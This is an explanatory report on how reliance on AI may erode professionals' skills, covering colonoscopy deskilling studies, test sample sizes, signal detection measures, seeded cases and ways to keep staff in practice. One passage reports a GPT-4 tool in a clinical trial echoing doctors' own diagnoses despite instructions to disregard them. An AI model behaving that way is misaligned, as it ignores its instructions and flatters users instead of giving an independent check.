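On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. A centre with no earlier records would have compared this with the 22.4% found without AI and concluded that AI was helping. Earlier records would have shown that both rates were below the original 28.4%. The 25.3% is not significantly different from either of the other two rates, so the comparison illustrates why a baseline matters but doesn't prove that AI made detection worse even when it was on.

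Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar loss of unaided skill may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an independent appraisal of the Polish study, Zhou (2025) considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had used it before.

### What else could explain the fall

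The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take other patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If doctors were more rushed, they might have found fewer adenomas for that reason alone. But they were also doing less screening, so their total workload may have risen by much less than the number of examinations in the study.

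Records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would help to settle this, but the researchers had none. Zhou points out that inspection time can greatly affect detection.

The proportion of patients who were men also rose from 38% in the first period to 45% in the second, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the rate. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to a day without AI.

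Other measures of performance did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This was similar to the drop in the main measure, but could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed. Doctors may have mostly missed less important growths, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

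The largest declines were at the centres that started with the highest detection rates. At one, the rate fell from 39.7% to about 28%. This might be because better doctors have more skill to lose. But an unusually good three months is also likely to be followed by a more ordinary three months, whether or not a centre introduces AI in between. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

One of the lead researchers, Romańczyk, believes the drop is real but concedes that the team couldn't control many variables, according to Brumfiel (2025). In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less alarming explanation. When software reliably spots growths, doctors may put more effort into other things, such as making sure the camera covers the whole bowel. This is harmless only if they can still spot growths when the software is off or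 wrong, so van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating", which seems fair.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI. The researchers matched similar patients from the two kinds of room, which left 4,712 examinations, and kept a running comparison of results with the expected rate. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI arrived improved even in the rooms without it, while the others stayed about the same.

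That is reassuring, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which might hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, the patients in the two kinds of room may have differed despite the matching, since the study wasn't randomised. Either way, the overall detection rate can be high even as detection of the most serious cases gets worse, so a test should report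 the two separately.

In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closest to the order set out above. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, with it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The measure was the share of examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more:

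| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group changed significantly once the AI was gone. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the inexperienced group showed almost no improvement (odds ratio 1.03), although its unadjusted rates suggest it kept more than half of what it gained with AI. One reason for the discrepancy is that the three of the seven doctors who started with the lowest rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. If each doctor had done the same share of examinations as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below where it started. An office that tests whoever happens to be on duty could be misled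 in the same way, because the mix of staff may change between tests.

### Comparing the three studies

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer prevention, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. But the studies differed in almost every respect that matters:

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | Adenoma detection over time | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
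| AI system | ENDO-AID (Olympus) | One whose developers were on the research team | GI Genius (Medtronic) |
| Exposure to AI | About three months | Up to three years | 69 to 312 examinations per doctor |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days | In half of the rooms | After the AI was removed |

The last row may matter most. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, so they may have been used to waiting for the boxes to appear, while the Norwegian doctors had to manage without it from then on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once the AI has gone. If so, averaging over a whole phase could hide it. For example, if a doctor finds polyps in 22% of the first 20 examinations without AI and in the usual 28% of the next 80, the average is 26.8%, which looks like no change. A hospital worried about a one-day software failure needs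 to know the rate in those first examinations.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have used AI too little to become dependent on it. It did not improve their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been reluctant to use it. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, so what they learned in between may have made up for any loss of skill.

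A result for finding polyps may also not apply to the rest of the examination. *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of doctors in Montreal improved at a different task, judging what kind of polyp they had found.

### Why "no significant change" can still mean a loss

For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the range around the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The result is therefore compatible with a loss of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland, or with a small gain. For inexperienced doctors, the low end of the range also means a loss of about five points.

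The Polish range, 0.53 to 0.89, and the range for experienced Norwegian doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. If the true fall in the Polish detection rate were two to five points, neither study's result would be surprising. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things, but it suggests that their results contradict each other much less than their conclusions do.

The Norwegian study was also fairly small for its purpose. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each of the two groups to detect a change from 30% to 35%. The standard formula gives about 1,376 per phase, so the plan provided enough examinations only if the two groups were combined.

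An organisation should decide before the test how large a loss it could accept, then check whether the result rules out anything larger. If a hospital could tolerate a fall of six points, the Norwegian result for experienced doctors would be good enough. If it could tolerate only three, the result would not rule out a larger loss, and the hospital would need more examinations.

### How many cases a test needs

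The number of cases needed in each period depends on the two rates, p₁ before and p₂ after:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which is called its power. For the Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036, or about 820 examinations before and 820 after.

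Nineteen doctors can manage that between them, but one doctor can't. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 examinations each in the three months before AI. At that pace, a single doctor would take years to notice even a large decline:

| Fall in detection rate | Examinations needed in each period | Time for one doctor to do them |
|---|---|---|
| 28.4% to 26.4% | 7,800 | 46 years |
| 28.4% to 22.4% | 820 | 5 years |
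| 28.4% to 18.4% | 280 | 20 months |
| 28.4% to 14.2% | 130 | 9 months |

Detecting a fall one-third as large takes roughly nine times as many cases, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. The number actually needed is somewhat higher, because examinations by the same doctor tend to be similar and so provide less information than the formula assumes.

Results for individuals need a lot of caution. Pedersen and colleagues counted six of their 13 doctors as having lost skill, five as having gained it and two as unchanged. But a doctor whose skill had not changed could easily score 12 points higher or lower in a second set of 100 examinations by chance. If a manager ranked staff on figures like these, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

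A doctor's report of not noticing any decline in their own performance is weak evidence either way, because a decline would be hard to notice. For a doctor who sees 100 patients over seven months, a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22% would mean finding adenomas in six fewer patients over that time.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A detection rate can fall because people have become worse at noticing problems, or because they notice just as many but have become more reluctant to report them. Romańczyk told Science in Poland that the team didn't know whether doctors saw less without AI or carried out the examination differently.

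Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can separate the two explanations. It assumes that each case gives the observer some impression of how suspicious it is. Problem cases seem more suspicious on average than normal ones, but the impressions overlap, so the observer has to choose a level of suspicion above which to report a problem. This level is called the criterion. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime").

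Both can be calculated from sensitivity and specificity:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

criterion = [z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(84%) is about 1, because 84% of the area under the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle. Similarly, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(93%) is about 1.5. A criterion of zero means that the observer has no bias towards either answer, and a positive criterion means that they are reluctant to report a problem.

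Imagine two benefits officers, Anna and Ben, who have identical scores before their office introduces AI. A year later, the office tests them again with the AI off:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both officers before AI | 84% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Anna a year later | 69% | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ben a year later | 69% | 93% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Anna and Ben both now miss 31% of frauds, so a test that counted only the frauds they caught would give them the same score. But Anna also wrongly accuses far more families than before, because she has become worse at telling fraudulent applications from sound ones. Ben can tell them apart as well as ever, but he has become more cautious about accusing anyone, perhaps because he is used to the AI flagging fraud. Anna needs to relearn the skill, whereas Ben may only need to hear that he is letting too many frauds through.

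The colonoscopy studies can't make this distinction, because a detection rate counts successes but not false alarms, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. The Norwegian measure also relied on doctors judging the size of each polyp by eye, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that inexperienced doctors overestimate it. A doctor who began to record 4-millimetre polyps as 5 millimetres would appear to be detecting more polyps.

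A low d′ doesn't explain why someone does badly. A doctor who moves the camera too quickly will miss growths that never appeared on the screen, and these misses lower d′ just as much as failing to recognise growths that did appear. d′ also can't be calculated if someone catches every problem, because z(100%) is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to the number caught and one to the total.

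### Using seeded cases

A seeded case is one with a known answer that the organisation places in ordinary work to test whether people notice it. Seeding cases gives results much faster than waiting for real ones. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 84% to 69%, an office needs about 120 frauds in each period. If 5% of applications are fraudulent, that means 2,400 ordinary applications per period, and somebody would have to investigate them all to identify the frauds. With seeded cases, 20 officers could do six each, and the office would have the result as soon as they finished.

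That answer is about the team, and six cases give very little information about any one officer. An officer who catches 84% of frauds has about a 35% chance of catching all six, and one who catches 69% still has an 11% chance.

Staff can work through seeded cases with the AI off, which tests their unaided performance. The office can also test for automation bias by leaving the AI on and attaching a wrong suggestion to a case, such as a summary that leaves out a key fact, to see whether anyone objects. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians overrule the AI and auditing their unaided competence, but notes that nobody has yet shown that either works as a safety measure.

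A fair comparison over time requires different cases in each round, because people remember striking ones, but both rounds must be equally hard. The simplest solution is to use two sets of cases, A and B. Half of the staff get A in the first round and B in the second, and the other half get the reverse. If B turns out to be harder, that affects both rounds equally.

Each round should also include sound cases that look suspicious. Without them, the office can't measure false alarms, and officers who flag everything will get a perfect score.

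Seeded cases can distort the work they are meant to measure, because people look harder when problems are more common, as the research on mammograms found. If the office handles 5,000 applications in three months and adds 120 seeded frauds, the share of frauds rises from 5% to about 7%. Spreading the same 120 over a year and 20,000 applications raises it only to 5.6%, but the office waits four times as long for the results.

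A more basic limit is that somebody has to think of the errors to plant. Staff may do well on invented frauds and still miss a new kind that nobody has imagined. Real cases that people once missed, with the names and dates changed, make better material, but they include only mistakes that someone eventually discovered.

Some work doesn't allow seeding. Nobody can plant an adenoma in a patient, and having doctors watch recorded examinations doesn't test how well they handle the camera. Where seeding is possible, the office needs a reliable way to withdraw each seeded case before anyone acts on it, so that a planted fraud doesn't lead to an investigation or delay a real family's payment. Staff should know that the office uses seeded cases, but not which ones they are. Someone who discovers a secret test may later mistake a real fraud for another test.

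## Keeping skills in use

A test can show that staff are losing skill, but they need practice to keep it. The simplest way to preserve that practice is to change when staff see the AI's answer, and an organisation can add other measures as needed. Most of these measures have sensible arguments behind them but few studies, and hardly any studies measure whether staff are still good at the work months later.

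| Measure | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first, then seeing the AI's answer | Time on each case | Tested for accuracy, but not for keeping skill |
| Scheduled work without AI | Slower and possibly worse decisions | Only recommended |
| Simulations and archived cases | Time away from real work | Compulsory for pilots, only recommended for doctors |
| Taking turns with raw records | Reading time and handovers | Untested |
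| Protected practice for beginners | Slower trainees and more supervision | Only recommended |
| Tools that prompt people to think | Redesigning the tool | Tested in short experiments |

### Judging first

Under this rule, a person reads the raw record and writes down a judgement before the AI's answer appears. The person then compares the two and makes a final decision.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared judging first with seeing the AI's suggestions first. Seventy US doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The group that saw the AI's suggestions before answering scored 85%. The other group scored 75% on its own, then 82% after seeing the suggestions. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be chance, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about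 ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (p = 0.026), so judging first may reduce accuracy somewhat.

One reason may be that the AI tended to repeat the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the model had instructions to disregard the doctor's answer. A hospital can prevent it by giving the AI the case without the doctor's answer.

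Judging first took about a minute longer per case, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. By scoring the first answers, an organisation can keep a running record of unaided performance. Everett and colleagues got their 75% figure this way. They didn't test whether either order preserves skill, so the case for judging first rests on the practice it provides.

To resist false alarms, radiologists may also need to read a scan before they consult AI. An essay in TIME describes a Duke University test of an AI tool for brain scans. The tool helped experts find subtle swelling and bleeding but often flagged harmless blurs. The team recommended that radiologists read the scan carefully first and use the tool as a second opinion.

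The rule can fail if people don't wait for the second opinion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for medical emergencies that gave advice after a period of observation. In 103 of the 306 decisions where the advice would have been correct, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Software can prevent this by keeping a case open until the person has seen the advice, but in an emergency the delay may do more harm than the missed advice.

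### Scheduled work without AI

Staff can also do some real cases with the AI off, like the oncologist who made at least one radiotherapy plan a week by hand. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines in 2013 to make sure that all pilots got chances to fly by hand. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. The captain decides when this is appropriate, based on the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

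It is unclear whether the policy has worked. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of nine randomly chosen airlines by the US transport department's inspector general, found that the FAA had not determined whether its 2013 request had led to more hand-flying. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in. The audit came before the 2017 guidance, so it can't show whether the guidance worked better.

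Asking pilots how much they practise is not enough to show whether they have kept their manual skills. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on the manoeuvres tested ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the 4 they needed. The pilots could use only basic instruments in the test, so their everyday hand-flying may not have exercised the skills it measured. *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports a survey of 5,650 respondents which concluded that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice. The survey is evidence of what the industry believes, but it doesn't show how much practice pilots need.

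Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that hospitals set minimum amounts of unaided practice, possibly as quotas. The team includes flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, but the FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A quota can make people practise on a bad day, but without one, busy people may never practise. An office could set a monthly quota and let staff choose the days.

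### Archived cases and simulations

Staff can practise on old files or scans with the AI off and find out immediately whether they were right. This works like a seeded case, except that people know they are practising. They can also work through several rare cases in one afternoon.

Ong and colleagues note that pilots have to train in simulators; in the European Union, for example, they do so for 48 hours every three years. They want hospitals to simulate AI failures so that clinicians practise deciding when to overrule the system. They also want hospitals to introduce unannounced breaks from AI. Verdonk (2026), in *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters*, recommends exercises without AI and a minimum standard of unaided proficiency. For AI-written medical notes, *From authoring to editing* proposes that trainees hold a simulated consultation and then look for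 errors and omissions in the AI's account of it. None of these proposals comes with a trial showing that it preserves skill.

Simulations can become too predictable. The inspector general cites a 2013 study suggesting that what pilots practise in scripted emergencies may not carry over to real flights. One examiner also told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during assessments. In a useful exercise, therefore, staff work without the AI and aren't told which files contain a problem.

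### Taking turns with the raw records

People who see only flagged cases can lose their sense of what is normal. To prevent this, staff can take turns reading a random selection of originals in full, including cases that the AI cleared. The organisation can also use these readings to check the AI.

No trial seems to have tested this as a way of keeping skill, and Ong and colleagues don't propose it. Turns would probably come too rarely. If one person in a team of ten does it each month, each person waits ten months between turns. People can lose much of a skill in that time, so having two people do it each month would be safer.

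Taking turns also spreads practice more evenly. The FAA noted in 2013 that some pilots may get less practice flying by hand on flights with extra crew. An office could easily have the same problem if one keen employee reads all the originals.

### Protecting beginners' practice

Beginners need more protection because they have less skill to rely on. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded to an AI's false alarms about bulging blood vessels in the brain. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. But the study was small, and in Dratsch's experiment even very experienced radiologists followed wrong advice.

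In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. They recommend that doctors have basic competence in standard procedures before using AI, and 93% of the experts who voted agreed. They also want hospitals to monitor performance before, during and after AI's introduction, and raise the possibility of a period without AI to see how doctors do alone. But the curriculum is based on expert opinion because there were no prospective studies. It makes no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn the basic skills first.

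Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' use of AI until they have basic clinical competence. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) warns against always letting AI draw up the first list of possible diagnoses. However, a ban is hard to enforce. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a presentation for medical teachers, warns that if supervisors don't show trainees how to use AI, they will use it "badly — and privately".

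Supervisors can instead discuss how trainees use it. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, propose a framework called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. In Ochsner's version, the supervisor:

1. asks for the trainee's own diagnosis and what the trainee asked the AI,
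2. asks for evidence for and against the diagnosis, and whether the trainee read the AI's sources,
3. asks where the trainee and the AI disagreed, and who was right,
4. teaches the medical reasoning and the use of AI together, and
5. advises on how to use AI safely.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a framework in which trainees must state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation. The framework needs no new software, but it needs a supervisor with time to talk. Abdulnour and colleagues propose it in a review article, so it is a recommendation rather than a tested remedy for never-skilling. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed an AI's wrong answers, which suggests that trainees need some help of this kind.

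### Tools that prompt people to think

A tool can do some of what a supervisor does. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave hints by default and a full answer only on request. After each problem, some of these people also got feedback on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to notice about their own understanding.

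People who got the feedback asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems, compared with about 16% for those who didn't. They then got about 66% of the test questions right, compared with 60% for the others. The feedback seems to have worked mainly by breaking a habit. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it.

The improvement in test scores is uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. The odds ratio for a correct answer was 1.51, with a range from 0.98 to 2.33, which is compatible with no effect. People who had only the feedback scored 67%, about the same as the 65% scored by people who practised without AI. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show what happens after people have seen the same message hundreds of times.

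Maier and colleagues also tried giving some people fewer points when they asked for more help. These people used the assistant less, but they didn't request significantly fewer full answers, and their test scores didn't improve. An employer who simply discourages AI use may get a similar result.

Other tools withhold the answer, like the tutor that prevented most of the harm in the Turkish school trial. But Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. An employee with a deadline can also get around the restriction by opening another chatbot.

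### Why a rule to "review" the output often fails

Many organisations rely on a simpler rule that a person must review what the AI produces. Suppose an officer has seven hours to review 60 files, and reading one properly takes 20 minutes. The officer has time to read only 21 properly. Unless the organisation provides the other 13 hours, the officer will skim. Because the AI is usually right, skimming rarely causes a visible problem, and an approved file looks the same whether the officer read it or not.

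One cancer specialist in the radiotherapy study admitted, "I approve too quickly." Ehsan and colleagues also recorded the remark, "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway."

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked radiologists after they began using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they disagreed with nearly 30% of the clots it flagged, but within two years that fell to about 13%. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning its findings. The disagreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which, so a hospital would also have to check who was right in a sample of cases.

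Software can also encourage quick approval. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a viewer that showed radiologists the AI's verdict in their list of cases before they opened a scan. The viewer also listed "normal" scans separately for faster reading, and some radiologists read all of these one after another. Reading this way may be a good use of their time, but it is not an independent check. Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person makes different mistakes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes that, for eye scans, having a person settle conflicting readings can't correct an error that the readers share with the AI.

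Even aviation hasn't solved this. The inspector general cites a 1994 study that found monitoring errors by pilots in 31 of 37 US airline accidents. Yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, and FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening to what pilots called out.

A better rule requires something that a person can produce only by reading the original, such as a decision made before seeing the AI's answer or a relevant fact that the summary left out. The organisation also has to limit how many files each person reviews. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

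### Is it fair to practise on real patients?

Switching off a good AI system so doctors can practise without it can harm the patients they see that day. In the MASAI trial, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If a hospital screened 10,000 women a year and switched off the AI for 5% of them, it would find about 0.7 fewer cancers a year, or seven in ten years. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, but others would. The women screened without AI would be taking a risk so that doctors keep the skills to help other patients, and many would refuse if asked.

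Letting skills fade can also harm patients, although it is harder to say which ones. As an invented example of a breakdown, suppose the AI is down for two weeks a year, and radiologists who are out of practice would find 4 cancers per 1,000 women during that time instead of 5. Keeping them in practice would prevent about 0.4 missed cancers a year, fewer than the 0.7 that the practice would cause. The practice would be worthwhile only if it also helped radiologists catch enough of the AI's errors during the other 50 weeks. Being ready for a failure therefore doesn't automatically justify switching off the AI.

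The objection is weaker if the AI adds little. Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in which detection software did not improve colonoscopy in everyday use, although the large US comparison did find a benefit. A hospital should use its own results to estimate how much a patient would lose without the AI.

In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the present quality of health care "immoral" and says that avoiding AI out of fear is therefore not a neutral choice. But Wachter also wants doctors to maintain their skills, because AI tools aren't always available, and suggests designing tools that periodically test or coach their users.

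Practising on archived cases avoids the ethical problem, since no patient depends on the answer. It suits work with scans and files, but a doctor can't learn to move a camera through the bowel by watching recordings. People may also take less care when nothing is at stake.

If a person reads first and the AI checks afterwards, staff get practice on real cases and every patient still benefits from the AI. This is probably the best approach for most reading work, even though Everett and colleagues found weak signs in their trial that it is slightly less accurate than showing the AI's answer first. It is less suitable for colonoscopy, because the camera may have moved on by the time the AI gives a second opinion.

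A hospital can also have just a few specialists keep practising the skill. Fewer patients then have their cases handled without AI, and each specialist gets enough practice. But two specialists can't do the work of ten people when the system fails, and colleagues who have lost the skill may not realise when they need help. This arrangement makes most sense for rare procedures, where sharing a few cases among ten people would leave nobody good at them.

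Switching off a clearly beneficial AI for real scans or files is therefore hard to justify when staff could read them first and then have the AI check their work. For hands-on work without a realistic simulator, a hospital may have no alternative to switching it off. The hospital could then choose low-risk patients, have an experienced colleague watch and let patients refuse.

### An illustrative plan for ten people

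A hypothetical benefits office has seven experienced officers and three trainees, who each work 140 hours a month. They handle 1,400 applications a month. An application takes 40 minutes if the officer works from the AI's summary, and 70 minutes if the officer reads the whole file, makes a decision and then checks it against the AI's. These figures, and those in the plan, are illustrative.

Before the office introduces the AI, everyone works through 24 archived applications, half of them fraudulent. This takes about 120 hours in total and gives the office a baseline. The monthly routine is then:

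| Activity | Who does it | Cases a month | Extra hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge real applications before seeing the AI's answer | 7 experienced officers, 8 cases each | 56 | 28 |
| The same | 3 trainees, 40 cases each | 120 | 60 |
| Judge archived applications without AI | Everyone, 4 cases each | 40 | 20 |
| Look for errors planted in AI summaries of archived applications | Everyone, 2 cases each | 20 | 10 |
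| Read applications that the AI cleared | 2 people for a day, in turn | 42 | 14 |
| Discuss trainees' cases with a supervisor | 3 trainees, 4 of their cases each | 12 | 6 |
| Rehearse an AI breakdown | Everyone, 90 minutes every three months | None | 5 |
| Total | | | 143 |

The plan takes about 10% of the office's working time. Using the AI's summary for every application would save 700 hours a month, so the office gives up about a fifth of that saving. At €40 an hour, the plan costs around €5,700 a month. The office can weigh this cost against the expected errors using the rule for keeping some work by hand.

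The office picks the real applications at random, so that officers see ordinary ones as well as suspicious ones. It runs the AI on every application before it sends the decision, so no family loses the benefit of the check. Everyone spends a day on the cleared files every five months.

If half of the archived applications that people judge without AI are fraudulent, the office collects 120 fraud cases every six months, about enough to detect a large fall in the team's sensitivity.

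Skilled staff would still be short of time in a real breakdown. At 70 minutes per application, they could handle about 1,200 a month, so 200 would have to wait. The office should use its rehearsals to decide which applications should wait.

If the results stay steady for a year, the office could halve the number of cases that experienced officers judge first, which would save 14 hours a month. Each trainee should continue with 40 cases until they do as well without AI as the experienced officers did at the start.

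## How small delegations add up across society

An office that follows a plan like this can keep its own staff practised, but it also depends on auditors, suppliers and other agencies to look at evidence it never sees. If they have all handed that work to AI, a problem can be obvious in the raw records and still not reach anyone who could act on it.

### How nobody ends up reading the originals

Suppose a government introduces a benefits form that has no box for parents who share custody of a child. Many of them explain their situation in the margin. In this invented example, their notes could go unread as follows:

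1. Caseworkers read AI summaries of the forms, which save time and are usually accurate. The summaries cover the boxes but not the margins.
2. Managers read an AI report on the summaries and assume that caseworkers look at the forms.
3. The national auditor used to have staff read 500 forms a year. It now uses AI to check every form against the rules, which catches more mistakes, but no rule mentions the margins.
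4. The ministry uses AI to condense the auditor's findings into a brief. The minister assumes that the auditor would have noticed anything odd.
5. A member of parliament has AI draft a speech from the ministry's figures, and journalists have AI summarise the debate.

Each of these choices is sensible, and the auditor's choice even improves the audit by most measures, but together they mean that no person sees the notes.

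Organisations also have a financial reason to leave the reading to others. If reading a sample of forms costs €5,000 and is worth €2,000 to each of ten organisations, they would gain €15,000 between them after paying for it. But an organisation that pays for it alone loses €3,000, and may believe that another is already doing it.

The evidence is much better for the early links in such a chain than for the later ones:

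| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI summaries leave out details and doubts | Experiments and official checks |
| Repeated AI rewriting removes more | Simulations |
| Different models make similar mistakes | Tests on exam and forecasting questions |
| AI-written text enters the public record | Detection software, in several parliaments |
| Other AI systems summarise that text | Individual examples |
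| Nobody reads the originals at any stage | Conjecture |
| Society loses knowledge or control as a result | Theory |

### What a summary can and can't add

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets a limit on any chain of summaries. Call the facts X, the raw record Y and the summary Z. If the summariser has nothing to go on except the record, then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between the facts and the record, which measures how much the record reduces uncertainty about the facts on average. This result, the data processing inequality, means that no summary of the record can contain more information about what happened than the record does, however clever the summariser is, and that a summary of the summary can't recover what the first one lost.

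Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose half the applications in a group are fraudulent and the record gives the right answer 90% of the time. The record then provides 0.53 bits of information about whether an application is fraudulent. If a summary of the record reverses the answer at random in 10% of cases, it is right 82% of the time and provides 0.32 bits. A summary of that summary, with the same error rate, is right 76% of the time and provides 0.20 bits.

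The inequality doesn't apply if the summariser has other evidence. For example, an AI system might recognise a village mentioned in an asylum interview as the site of a known massacre, which adds information the transcript doesn't contain.

The inequality also concerns what an ideal reader could extract with unlimited time. A translation of a Kurdish letter contains no more information about its writer than the original, but an official who can't read Kurdish learns nothing from the original. A minister will learn more from a good two-page summary than from 50,000 unopened responses. The inequality is therefore a good reason to keep the originals and have somebody open them, but a poor reason to avoid summaries.

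### Layers and copies

Suppose information passes through three layers of AI summary on its way to the top of an organisation, and each layer keeps 90% of the important exceptions (cases that don't fit the general pattern). If the layers miss exceptions independently, 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the top. If all three use the same model and it always drops the same exceptions, the later layers lose nothing more and 90% reach the top. Using one model throughout therefore looks better to the organisation.

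It looks much worse when three readers each check the original:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions that get through three layers | 73% | 90% |
| Exceptions that all three readers miss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

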